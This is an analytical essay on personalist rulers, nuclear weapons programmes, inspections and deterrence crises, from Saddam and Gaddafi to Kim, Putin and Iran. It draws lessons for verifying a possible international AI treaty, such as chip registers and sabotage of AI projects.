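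An AI treaty would probably face a harder test than the NPT did, because it would ask the leading powers to give up something they are already pursuing. The nuclear data give reason to expect personalist rulers to cheat more, but they don't show how much inspection would deter them. That depends partly on what a ruler wants to hide and from whom, which a yearly count of nuclear programmes does not record.

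## What the archives show about weapons programmes and inspections in Iraq and Libya

Saddam Hussein often recorded his meetings with advisers, and the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 captured the tapes along with many of his government's files, so historians can follow what a personalist ruler and his officials said to each other while foreign inspectors searched for weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, has combined these records with the private papers of Iraqi scientists and UN inspectors. She also interviewed Libyan officials before Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Two cases are too few to estimate what share of compliant rulers evade inspection, but Saddam is at least one clear example.

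### What Saddam and Gaddafi knew

Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both sought nuclear weapons for decades and failed to get them. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, attributes this largely to how they held on to power. Saddam built a bloated state full of competing agencies, and Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's institutions in his Cultural Revolution during the 1970s. As a result, neither state could plan, run and review a complicated technical project. Neither man knew any nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of what was happening.

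Instructions from the top could be vague too. When Saddam decided in 1979 to explore a nuclear weapon, a research director told Iraq's scientific leaders only that he wanted a more "strategic" direction, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The scientists took this to mean a bomb and later joked that they were working on "unclear physics".

In 1985 a senior official promised Saddam that Iraq's nuclear programme would achieve its objectives by 1990, apparently without asking the others in charge. By 1987 the scientists could see that they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency. This backfired, because Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran that agency, and Saddam put him in charge of the nuclear programme. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking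 foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the programme began to make progress. In the autumn of 1990 he told Saddam that Iraq was close to having a bomb, which wasn't true.

Libya's programme was in a much worse state. Braut-Hegghammer writes in Good Authority that some staff stayed at home because of the commute and others took second jobs because the pay was so low. Egyptian employees went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Technicians left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of a Soviet research reactor. Throughout the 1980s Libyan scientists tried to make centrifuges, which enrich uranium for a bomb, but produced none.

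Gaddafi tried to buy the nuclear technology that Libya couldn't build itself. Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, recounts that in about 2001 the country paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. By the end of 2002 Libya had nine of them running together. Braut-Hegghammer has called the Libyan effort more a plan than a programme. Pauly thinks this understates it, since Libya had also acquired a Chinese warhead design and its leaders believed they were only a few years from a weapon. Either way, a ruler with money could make up for some of the damage he had done to his own institutions by buying technology abroad. A ruler today might do the same with smuggled chips or stolen AI models.

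Personalist rule may thus make a state worse at building what its rivals fear. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that personalist dictators in weak states are less likely to succeed, and contrasts them with Iran, a stronger state with an advanced nuclear infrastructure. Even so, she thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait, so incompetence is a poor safeguard. Israeli intelligence did not hear of the secret enrichment work until 1989, and its extent surprised the United States after the 1991 Gulf War. MAIM requires rivals to have a roughly similar idea of how far a project has got, but Saddam overestimated how close he was to a bomb and his enemies underestimated it.

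### Israel's strike on Osirak

The closest precedent for sabotaging a personalist ruler's AI project is probably Israel's campaign against Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq bought from France. The campaign escalated much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine for AI. Israel first asked France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press, as Bennett Ramberg describes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up a warehouse in southern France where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombings at suppliers' offices and the assassination of three scientists followed, but the project continued. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

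Israel made no public threat before the raid, so it was more prevention than deterrence. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced the red line two days later. Saddam was nonetheless aware of the danger and undeterred by it. Pauly finds that his regime believed Israel was prepared to use force, and got ready for both conventional and nuclear attacks without slowing its nuclear work.

Supporters of the strike say it gained vital time. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argued that a shorter delay was enough, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed then ended the programme for good. Jeremy Tamsett made the most detailed case, arguing that Iraq had planned to use plutonium from the reactor and without it had to enrich uranium, which created supply, scientific and engineering problems that it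 hadn't solved by 1991. In 2025 the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* used the argument again, citing Iraq as a country that never successfully restarted its programme and predicting the same for Iran after that year's attacks.

The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor achieved little and may have backfired. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA expected Osirak to produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis about 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. At the rate the Iraqis expected, producing enough for one bomb would have taken at least two and a half years. Iraq would also have had to move highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times in front of French technicians who were always there, and France could have stopped supplying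 fuel.

After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Some of this history depends on former Iraqi scientists who contradict one another, so the figures may be unreliable. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice. International inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

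The weakest part of Reiter's argument may be his confidence in inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, missed Iraq's enrichment programme throughout the 1980s. A later head of the agency compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold". However, watching one declared reactor with foreign engineers on site is much easier than finding a hidden laboratory.

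*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't previously existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. This middle position seems the most convincing, because supporters and critics of the strike are partly measuring different things. Supporters count the lost reactor, while critics count the new scientists and money. Before the strike, Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting, partly because Saddam had jailed the people it needed. A ruler who can neglect a project on his own authority can also quickly make it a priority, and the attack gave Saddam a reason to do so. His interest later faded again as the war with Iran took precedence.

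The effect of a strike probably depends on how advanced the target's programme is. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with almost no nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process may speed up its programme. States in between could do either. If AI follows the same pattern, sabotage would work best on a country with a few imported chips and might well lead China, which can make some of its own, to speed up. Bombing a data centre could also falsely reassure the attacker, as the destruction of Osirak did, if the developers had saved their model elsewhere.

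### Weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret

In April 1991, the UN Security Council resolution that ended the Gulf War required Iraq to give up all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors verify that it had done so. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until the Council decided that Iraq had done enough, and some Council members had just fought a war against Saddam.

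Iraq's scientists recommended declaring everything, as Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explains in *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture at Oxford. They pointed out that nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Kamil overruled them and ordered officials to declare only what foreigners already knew and to hide the rest in the few weeks before the inspectors arrived. At one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without detectable traces of uranium. Elsewhere, officials drove documents out of the back door as the inspectors came in at the front. Within months, inspectors had photographed a convoy carrying equipment usable only in a nuclear weapons programme.

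Iraq now had weapons that the UN didn't know about and that Iraq was afraid to admit to. Saddam's government secretly destroyed most of them in 1991, along with many of the records. Iraq had largely disarmed but couldn't prove it. Inspectors wanted to account for every warhead and every tonne of chemicals, and no one could count what Iraqi soldiers had already burned, blown up or buried. After his capture, Saddam conceded that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When his American questioner asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he called it a very good question and didn't answer.

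In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to keep its future options open, and only secondarily because it feared exposing its past. That judgement was reasonable, and probably right at first. Saddam had ordered the centrifuge work to resume straight after the war, and Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist who ran it, initially thought the deception was meant to preserve the programme. By 1993 Obeidi had concluded that the deception had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure. The obstruction looked much the same from outside, so the CIA had little reason to revise its view. Inspectors under an AI agreement could face the same problem if a ruler gave up cheating halfway through but kept obstructing them.

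### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the trap that Iraq had made for itself the "cheater's dilemma". Admitting more violations made sanctions relief less likely because the admissions proved that the government had lied, but continuing to deny them also kept sanctions in place.

In 1995, Iraqi officials argued over whether to admit to a biological weapons programme, of which inspectors already had strong evidence. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's most senior ministers, wanted to admit to it, since Iraq had confessed to nearly everything else. Kamil objected that earlier declarations had hidden the biological weapons in the accounts of chemical ones, so a confession would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted producing biological agents in large quantities but denied ever putting them into weapons, which nobody believed.

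In August 1995 Kamil quarrelled with other members of Saddam's family and defected to Jordan. The government did not know what he would reveal, so it decided to release everything he might know about. Officials filled a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm with boxes of documents, then hinted to inspectors to look there. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, Western governments took the boxes as evidence of how well Iraq could deceive them.

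Saddam's own officials were a further obstacle. Braut-Hegghammer finds that when the threat of invasion led the regime to order full cooperation in 2002 and 2003, some staff refused. Ministers and senior officials spent hours pleading with them, explaining that the order was real and that disobedience would lead to war. Some people hid centrifuge designs and other papers in their gardens, either to sell them or because they expected the regime to fall. Officials had reason to suspect that an order to confess might be a trap, or that Saddam would punish them for what they disclosed. Senior figures did not believe Saddam when he said that Iraq had no weapons left, and he kept asking whether any programmes were still active.

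The extra caution often made things worse. Before the inspectors returned in late 2002, the regime told staff not to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication, although Iraq had none. It also removed from its declaration some historical information it had already disclosed. Foreign governments interpreted such measures as attempts to clean up evidence.

Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He stresses what he calls the assurance dilemma: a threat works only if the target believes that complying will prevent the punishment. Saddam believed this less and less. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread". In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea of lifting sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 a US law made removing Saddam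 official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating that August, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

The two explanations are largely compatible. The tapes support Pauly's account of what Saddam expected from Washington, while disobedience by his subordinates explains why cooperation remained patchy even after he ordered it. Pauly admits that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect a reward.

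His evidence also complicates the idea that a ruler ignores harm to his country. Although Saddam shielded himself and his circle from the sanctions that impoverished Iraq, he still badly wanted them lifted. He responded to threats and incentives for much of the decade, but he lacked a reason to think that any available action would help.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

A popular explanation for Saddam's behaviour is that he wanted to look armed. Iran was Iraq's main enemy, and chemical weapons had helped him in the war of 1980 to 1988. His subjects had also seen what those weapons could do. UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that he feared looking weak to Iran, and American investigators reached the same conclusion after 2003. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes him as deliberately ambiguous to confuse enemies abroad and at home.

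The Iraqi records provide less support than one would expect for the idea of a bluff aimed at Iran, Israel or potential rebels. Pauly found no new evidence of one and thinks fear of the United States is a sufficient explanation. In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they worried that this would breach non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal details of their missiles. The concern about missiles is somewhat related to looking strong, but it was not a central theme.

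Saddam's own testimony is ambiguous about whether he bluffed to deter Iran. The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* reports that an FBI interviewer asked him how he would have faced Iran if inspectors had proved Iraq defenceless. He replied that he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. That suggests he feared Iran, but not that he deceived the UN to deter it. The wish to look armed may have been one of several motives, but it now seems a weaker explanation than the fear of punishment. The need to protect Saddam's residences and security services also explains some of the obstruction without any bluff.

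### How Libya disarmed in eight months

Gaddafi's disarmament in 2003 was much quicker. His son Seif al-Islam approached British intelligence early that year, and Libyan officials first met American and British officials in April. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. By the following September, everything it had bought from Khan had left the country.

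One-man rule made the deal easier to reach, since no party committee or parliament had to approve it. Gaddafi endorsed the announcement in a single written sentence. But one-man rule also made the deal fragile, because Gaddafi could change his mind, as negotiators on both sides knew. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December, Gaddafi tried to postpone the announcement, though he might have been expected to give in at once. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to reassure him in a half-hour telephone call.

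President George W. Bush's administration presented Libya's disarmament as a benefit of invading Iraq. Pauly argues that fear was not enough to make Gaddafi disarm. After the attacks of September 2001 made American threats more believable, Libya expanded its nuclear programme, and Gaddafi suspected for much of 2003 that the talks were a trap. Sources also disagree about whether the United States threatened him. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) finds no explicit threats or deadlines from the Bush administration, while Libya's former foreign minister recalled a private message in 2001 that Bush would destroy the weapons himself if Gaddafi kept them.

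Gaddafi's opponents reassured him partly by showing how much they knew, because a ruler loses little by admitting what his opponents can already prove. In October 2003 American and British officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it, and Libya let in a secret team of inspectors within two weeks. In November the Americans and British handed over a recording of Khan discussing the purchases with the head of Libya's programme. At the next inspection the Libyans admitted to seeking nuclear weapons and surrendered the warhead design. Kamil's defection had a similar effect in Iraq.

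Libya also still had its equipment, an advantage Iraq had given up, so inspectors could examine crates of parts and cylinders of uranium and then ship them out. The programme was small, and much of it had come from one smuggling network. Saddam dominated Iraq as thoroughly as Gaddafi dominated Libya, but his order to cooperate had to pass through a huge and frightened bureaucracy. A personalist ruler may be able to make a quick deal only if few people have to carry it out.

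### The lesson other rulers drew

When Gaddafi faced a rebellion in 2011, the United States, Britain and other NATO members intervened against him with air strikes. Rebels killed him that October. Britain and Libya had promised in a 2006 letter not to use force against each other. The United States had given no formal guarantee, but Pauly still regards the intervention as a broken assurance. In the accounts he examined, President Barack Obama's senior advisers did not raise the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene.

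In March 2011, months before Gaddafi died, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as PRI (2011) reported.

*Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), an essay on the North Korean affairs website 38 North, predicted that anyone in the elite who still favoured denuclearisation would now keep quiet. Kim Jong Un later spoke of learning "a lesson from the Middle Eastern countries", according to the Wilson Center's *North Korea's Lesson from Gaddafi*. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya probably did more to harden its nuclear policy than to create it.

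The lesson concerned rulers' own survival. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost both their regimes and their lives. Libya's case also reverses the usual worry that a personalist ruler's promises will not outlast him. The American president who made the nuclear bargain had left office, while Gaddafi was still in power and had kept his side of it.

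The lesson applies only partly to AI. China and Russia could stop work on superintelligence and still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, which Gaddafi did not have. But if their rulers believed that a rival's superintelligence could defeat those weapons, they might think that stopping would repeat his mistake.

### From weapons inspections to chip inventories

An AI agreement could recreate the cheater's dilemma from the start. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to register its chips. A government that had obtained some of them through smugglers would have to admit it and expose its suppliers. The Iraqis kept their declarations out of the newspapers partly to avoid exposing theirs. The government might instead omit the smuggled chips, but then it could not add them later without admitting that its first register was false. Letting countries declare past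 violations without penalty for a limited period would reduce the problem, but it would also reward smuggling done before the deadline.

Demands for perfect accounts could be equally harmful. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country owns a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and can account for all but 5,000, or 99.5 per cent. Breakdowns, theft and clerical errors might explain all the missing chips, but 5,000 working chips could pass the draft treaty's training limit in about two and a half days. If the country had scrapped them without witnesses, it would struggle to prove that it had, as Saddam did with his weapons. Inspectors should therefore watch chips being destroyed and have a way to check current activity without a complete history.

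The ruler might not know the true number of chips either. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a company or a provincial official would have good reason to hide some from the central government. An order to declare everything might be disbelieved, as Saddam's was. Rivals who discovered the hidden chips would probably assume the ruler had ordered them hidden.

Frontier AI differs from the Iraqi and Libyan programmes in ways that should help inspectors. Foreign companies make many of the chips, so inspectors could compare a country's register with the suppliers' sales records. Private firms also have accounts, electricity bills and customers, all of which leave records that inspectors could check. Their engineers can often find work abroad, where they could disclose what they know. In Iraq, Kamil's defection led to disclosures that four years of inspections had not produced. A ruler who understood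 this might stop key staff from travelling. But a trained model would be harder to control than Iraq's equipment, because an engineer can copy it far more easily than a scientist can bury centrifuge parts in a garden.

Private firms also weaken the argument that personalist rulers are bad at building advanced technology. Saddam had no independent way to judge his nuclear scientists, but a ruler can compare his country's AI models with foreign ones, and customers will notice if they are worse. Chinese companies can therefore make progress without the country's leader auditing every laboratory. If he moved the most advanced work into a secret state project, he would lose much of that outside check, and the project's managers would have the same reasons to report success as Saddam's scientists did.

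## How individual rulers behaved in nuclear crises

A ruler in a nuclear crisis has only days or weeks to decide whether to believe a foreign threat, so crises test deterrence more directly than long weapons programmes do. Some researchers conclude from these crises that a personalist ruler wants above all to stay alive and in power, so other states can deter him by threatening both (the survival view). Others conclude that isolation, humiliation and flattery distort his judgement so much that he may misread even a clear threat (the misperception view).

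For each case, it helps to ask what the ruler personally stood to lose, what his officials told him, what threat he faced, and what he did. Records of what officials told him are usually the sparsest.

### Why such rulers might be harder to deter

In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) warn that nuclear deterrence is becoming less reliable, partly because personalist dictators now lead some nuclear states. In one chapter, the political scientist Rose McDermott argues that these rulers are harder to deter than others. They face weak restraints, so their personality flaws influence policy more, and she argues that the dictator's dilemma keeps them from learning from mistakes.

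Much of McDermott's argument concerns shame, which she distinguishes from guilt. People can feel guilty about something nobody else knows, but they feel shame when others look down on them. If a rival humiliates a ruler in public, he may therefore want revenge, even at some risk to himself. McDermott expects economic sanctions to work poorly on such a ruler because ordinary citizens bear most of the cost. She suggests that he might value recognition of his status more than an end to sanctions, although democratic leaders may find recognition harder to give.

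McDermott says that the rulers who worry her most govern weak states, and that large bureaucracies restrained Stalin and Mao to some extent. Her argument may therefore apply less to China and Russia, which matter far more for AI than most weak states do.

### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The usual explanation is that Saddam wanted Kuwait's oil and a way out of about $80 billion in debt from his war with Iran. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, uses Iraqi records to argue that fear mattered more. As Soviet power declined, Saddam expected about five years in which nobody could restrain the United States, until Japan and Germany restored a balance. He believed Washington and Israel would use those years to undermine his regime. Kuwait was exceeding its oil quota, which hurt Iraq's economy, and by the summer he had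 concluded that the Kuwaiti royal family was part of the plot.

If Chardell is right, Saddam attacked because he cared about his survival. This complicates the survival view, because a largely imaginary threat made him more aggressive.

There is also good evidence that Saddam was isolated. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises talks by researchers who study his rule, including the historian Amatzia Baram and Kevin Woods, a retired US Army colonel. Baram says that Saddam's advisers thought the key to survival was never to give him bad news. Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion only four hours before Iraqi troops crossed the border. He was confident that his army could fight the Americans to a standstill, and that they would soon leave because they couldn't tolerate casualties. Woods adds that Saddam accepted only raw information from his intelligence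 services and did the analysis himself.

Chardell objects to explanations based on Saddam's supposed irrationality, and finds that Saddam and his advisers followed world events closely and argued about them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Advisers could probably debate the decline of the Soviet Union with little risk, since no answer reflected badly on Saddam. Telling him that his army was going to lose would have been much riskier.

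Saddam's invasion of Kuwait is weak evidence that he couldn't be deterred, because the United States barely tried. A week earlier, its ambassador, April Glaspie, told him that Washington took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. The harder test came when the UN Security Council authorised force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January 1991. Saddam kept his troops in Kuwait even though he could see a huge foreign army assembling in Saudi Arabia.

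### Why Saddam withheld his chemical weapons

Iraq had often used chemical weapons against Iran, but it didn't use them against the American-led coalition in 1991. Some American officials believed their threats had deterred Saddam. In January the US secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and warned him that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and the United States would remove the regime. Baker also brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush threatened "a terrible price".

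Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, doubt that these threats made much difference. Aziz refused to deliver the letter, and Saddam may never have read it. After his capture, Saddam said he hadn't known that Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. Baker had already threatened regime change if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, so Saddam had little reason to think that not using chemical weapons would save him. The letter also warned him not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and he had them burned anyway. Days after the Geneva meeting, he told commanders to have chemical and biological warheads ready for use against Israeli and Saudi cities in case of "great necessity".

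Other studies of the Iraqi records reach similar conclusions. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013) concludes that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in Iraq's decision not to use such weapons against Israel. David Palkki, who also spoke at the Washington Institute, finds that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if he didn't use chemical ones. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017) reports that a month before the invasion, Saddam told advisers that America, Britain and Israel would all use nuclear weapons "if the going gets hard". Palkki still considers the episode a success for deterrence, but attributes it to several factors rather than to any single threat.

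The most convincing explanation is that Saddam was saving the weapons for an emergency. According to Buch and Sagan, he wanted them to deter a nuclear attack and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. He later said that he "would have been called stupid" if he had used them for anything less. This remark fits easily into a coherent strategy, although McDermott takes it as a sign that Saddam cared more about what people thought of him than about the destruction he might cause. The survival view seems right about his motive, but foreign threats may have done little to restrain him.

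Saddam also prepared for his own death, telling his advisers that if they no longer heard his voice, they would hear someone else's and could take the order to attack from that person. A threat to kill a ruler can thus make escalation more automatic.

After the war Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had won, because the Americans had stopped before reaching Baghdad. McDermott cites this belief as an example of a ruler getting bad information. He was wrong about some things, including his claim that Iraq's chemical arsenal was 200 times as powerful as it had been in the war with Iran. But by the standard of his own survival, Saddam had done much better than his country, since he had kept his office and would hold it for another 12 years.

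### Mao's border conflict with the Soviet Union

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Mao's government seems to have wanted a reputation for resolve that would discourage Soviet pressure later. The attack was dangerous because China had tested its first nuclear weapon less than five years earlier and the Soviet arsenal was vastly larger. McDermott describes the attack as exceptionally risky.

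The Soviet Union responded with more troops and increasingly open hints of a nuclear strike. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials thought Moscow might attack China's nuclear weapons facilities. This makes 1969 an unusually close parallel to MAIM.

Mao got some independent advice by asking four senior marshals, some of whom had suffered in the Cultural Revolution, to study the international situation. In July they reported that a large Soviet attack was unlikely. A ruler can evidently get a considered opinion by asking for it, although the marshals' opinion was also reassuring.

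Chinese leaders became convinced that the Soviet nuclear threats were credible when they learned that Soviet officials had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, and its leaders had left Beijing by October. Historians still disagree about whether Mao approved the alert order issued by his defence minister, Lin Biao.

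Talks with the Soviet Union began the same month. The CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a gradually escalating Soviet campaign to stop Chinese patrols from taking control of disputed land. The campaign ended with China giving up the patrols and negotiating. Mao had gambled heavily, but he backed down once he believed the threat.

The Soviet Union's gains were limited. The two countries took more than a decade to settle the dispute, and China kept its nuclear weapons. According to the Hoover Institution, Mao afterwards ordered a nationwide effort to build up China's strategic depth. The threat against China's nuclear facilities helped produce border talks, but it also encouraged China to make itself harder to attack.

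### Kim Jong Un in 2017 and North Korea's nuclear law

In 2017 North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear bomb and its first missiles capable of reaching the American mainland. President Donald Trump promised "fire and fury" if North Korea kept threatening the United States, and told the UN that he might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. Kim Jong Un had good reason to fear for his life, because Saddam and Gaddafi had both died after losing power and South Korea was openly preparing a military unit to kill the North's leaders in a war. Outsiders don't know what Kim's officials told him.

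Kim kept testing missiles, two of which flew over Japan. His army announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with important military bases. After reviewing the plan, Kim said he would watch the Americans a little longer, and North Korea never carried it out. In November he declared his nuclear force complete, and the following June he met Trump in Singapore.

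Trump's insults did seem to affect Kim, who replied to the UN speech in a rare statement under his own name, calling Trump a "dotard". A ruler with no control over his pride might have gone ahead with the Guam plan, but Kim limited himself to words and tests, and then accepted a summit that gave him much of the status he wanted. This fits McDermott's advice about recognition, though it also suggests that humiliation doesn't always lead to violence.

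In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim sole command of its nuclear weapons. The law allows their use if an attack on the country's leadership is under way or appears imminent. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is supposed to follow automatically. Kim presumably wants to convince foreign governments that killing him would not prevent a nuclear strike. The law is a more formal version of Saddam's instructions in 1991, and under it a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

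### Putin and Ukraine in 2022

Vladimir Putin consulted very few people before deciding to invade Ukraine. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, he had members of his Security Council state their views one by one on television. When the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stumbled over his answer, Putin corrected him. According to later press investigations, officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had told Putin that the government in Kyiv would fall quickly. In March the White House said his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. The American government had an interest in embarrassing him, but Russia's failed advance on Kyiv is consistent with the claim.

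Putin was much better informed about the foreign response. CIA director William Burns had gone to Moscow in November 2021 and warned him of the consequences of an invasion. President Joe Biden had said publicly that he wouldn't send American troops to fight in Ukraine. Putin therefore faced a threat of sanctions but no threat from the United States to his life or his army, and he misjudged Ukraine more than he misjudged the foreign threat.

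Fears that Russia would use nuclear weapons grew that autumn, after Ukraine recaptured a large area in the north-east. Putin mobilised reservists, announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said he wasn't bluffing about using every means to defend Russian territory. The United States privately warned Moscow that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences". Burns later said there had been a genuine risk of it. NSI's *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, a set of slides by McDermott, lists Putin's information bubble, his narcissism and a possible sense of personal threat among the reasons for concern.

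In November, six weeks after annexing the Kherson region, Putin accepted a humiliating retreat from its capital rather than carry out his threat to use nuclear weapons. American warnings and Xi's public opposition to nuclear threats may have contributed, but it is impossible to separate their effect from the simpler possibility that he saw no military benefit in a nuclear strike.

### Two leaders who were not personalist rulers

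In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded the island. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for a public American promise not to invade and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He answered to the party's top committee, whose members removed him from office two years later.

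Khrushchev's accountability and the lack of anyone who could restrain Castro don't fully explain the contrast between them, because the same Soviet committee had approved sending the missiles. The two men also had very different things to lose. Khrushchev risked his reputation and his job, while Castro expected an invasion that would probably end his rule and his life. If he was going to die anyway, he had little more to lose in a nuclear war. The American promise not to invade Cuba gave him more to lose, although he was furious that Khrushchev hadn't consulted him.

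President Richard Nixon is a useful comparison because he took a nuclear risk deliberately and under little pressure. In October 1969, the month Mao's government was fleeing Beijing, he raised the alert level of American nuclear forces and sent nuclear-armed bombers on patrols over the Arctic. He wanted Soviet leaders to think he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, so that they would push North Vietnam to compromise. He kept the operation secret from Congress and the public, and an American president needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear launch, so on this issue Nixon was about as free as a personalist ruler.

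McDermott stresses the difference between being crazy and being unpredictable. A sane leader may create a risk of disaster that he can't fully control, hoping his rival gives way first. This didn't work for Nixon, since the Soviet Union didn't change its policy on Vietnam and may not have understood the signal. Foreign observers of the alert would have struggled to tell whether he was reckless or only pretending.

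### The attacks on Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as DW's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead, state media confirms* (2026) reported. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. After several ceasefires, the conflict remained unresolved in early December.

Scholars describe Iran's regime differently. *After Khamenei* (Vatanka, 2026) calls Khamenei a "singular authority" who shaped every major decision about war and peace, and a Washington Institute study of his life has a chapter titled "Personalist Leader". By contrast, the biographical chapter *Ali Hosseini Khamenei* emphasises how the constitution divides power. Iran has an elected president and parliament, and a Guardian Council that checks whether laws comply with Islamic law. The regime also survived Khamenei's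 death, which suggests it depended on more than one man. Iran is probably best treated as a mixed case.

Khamenei faced a more concrete threat than the other rulers. Israel had already bombed his country, and early in 2026 the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. He allowed negotiations but didn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Vatanka sees hubris in this period, since the regime knew that foreign intelligence services had penetrated it. But Khamenei may also have doubted that any concession would protect him. Disarming hadn't saved Gaddafi, and the American government later listed regime change among its reasons for the war.

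The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Inspectors haven't been able to enter the bombed sites since then, and Iran hasn't said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors enter. According to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), the head of Iran's nuclear program says there can be no inspections under threat of attack while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes.

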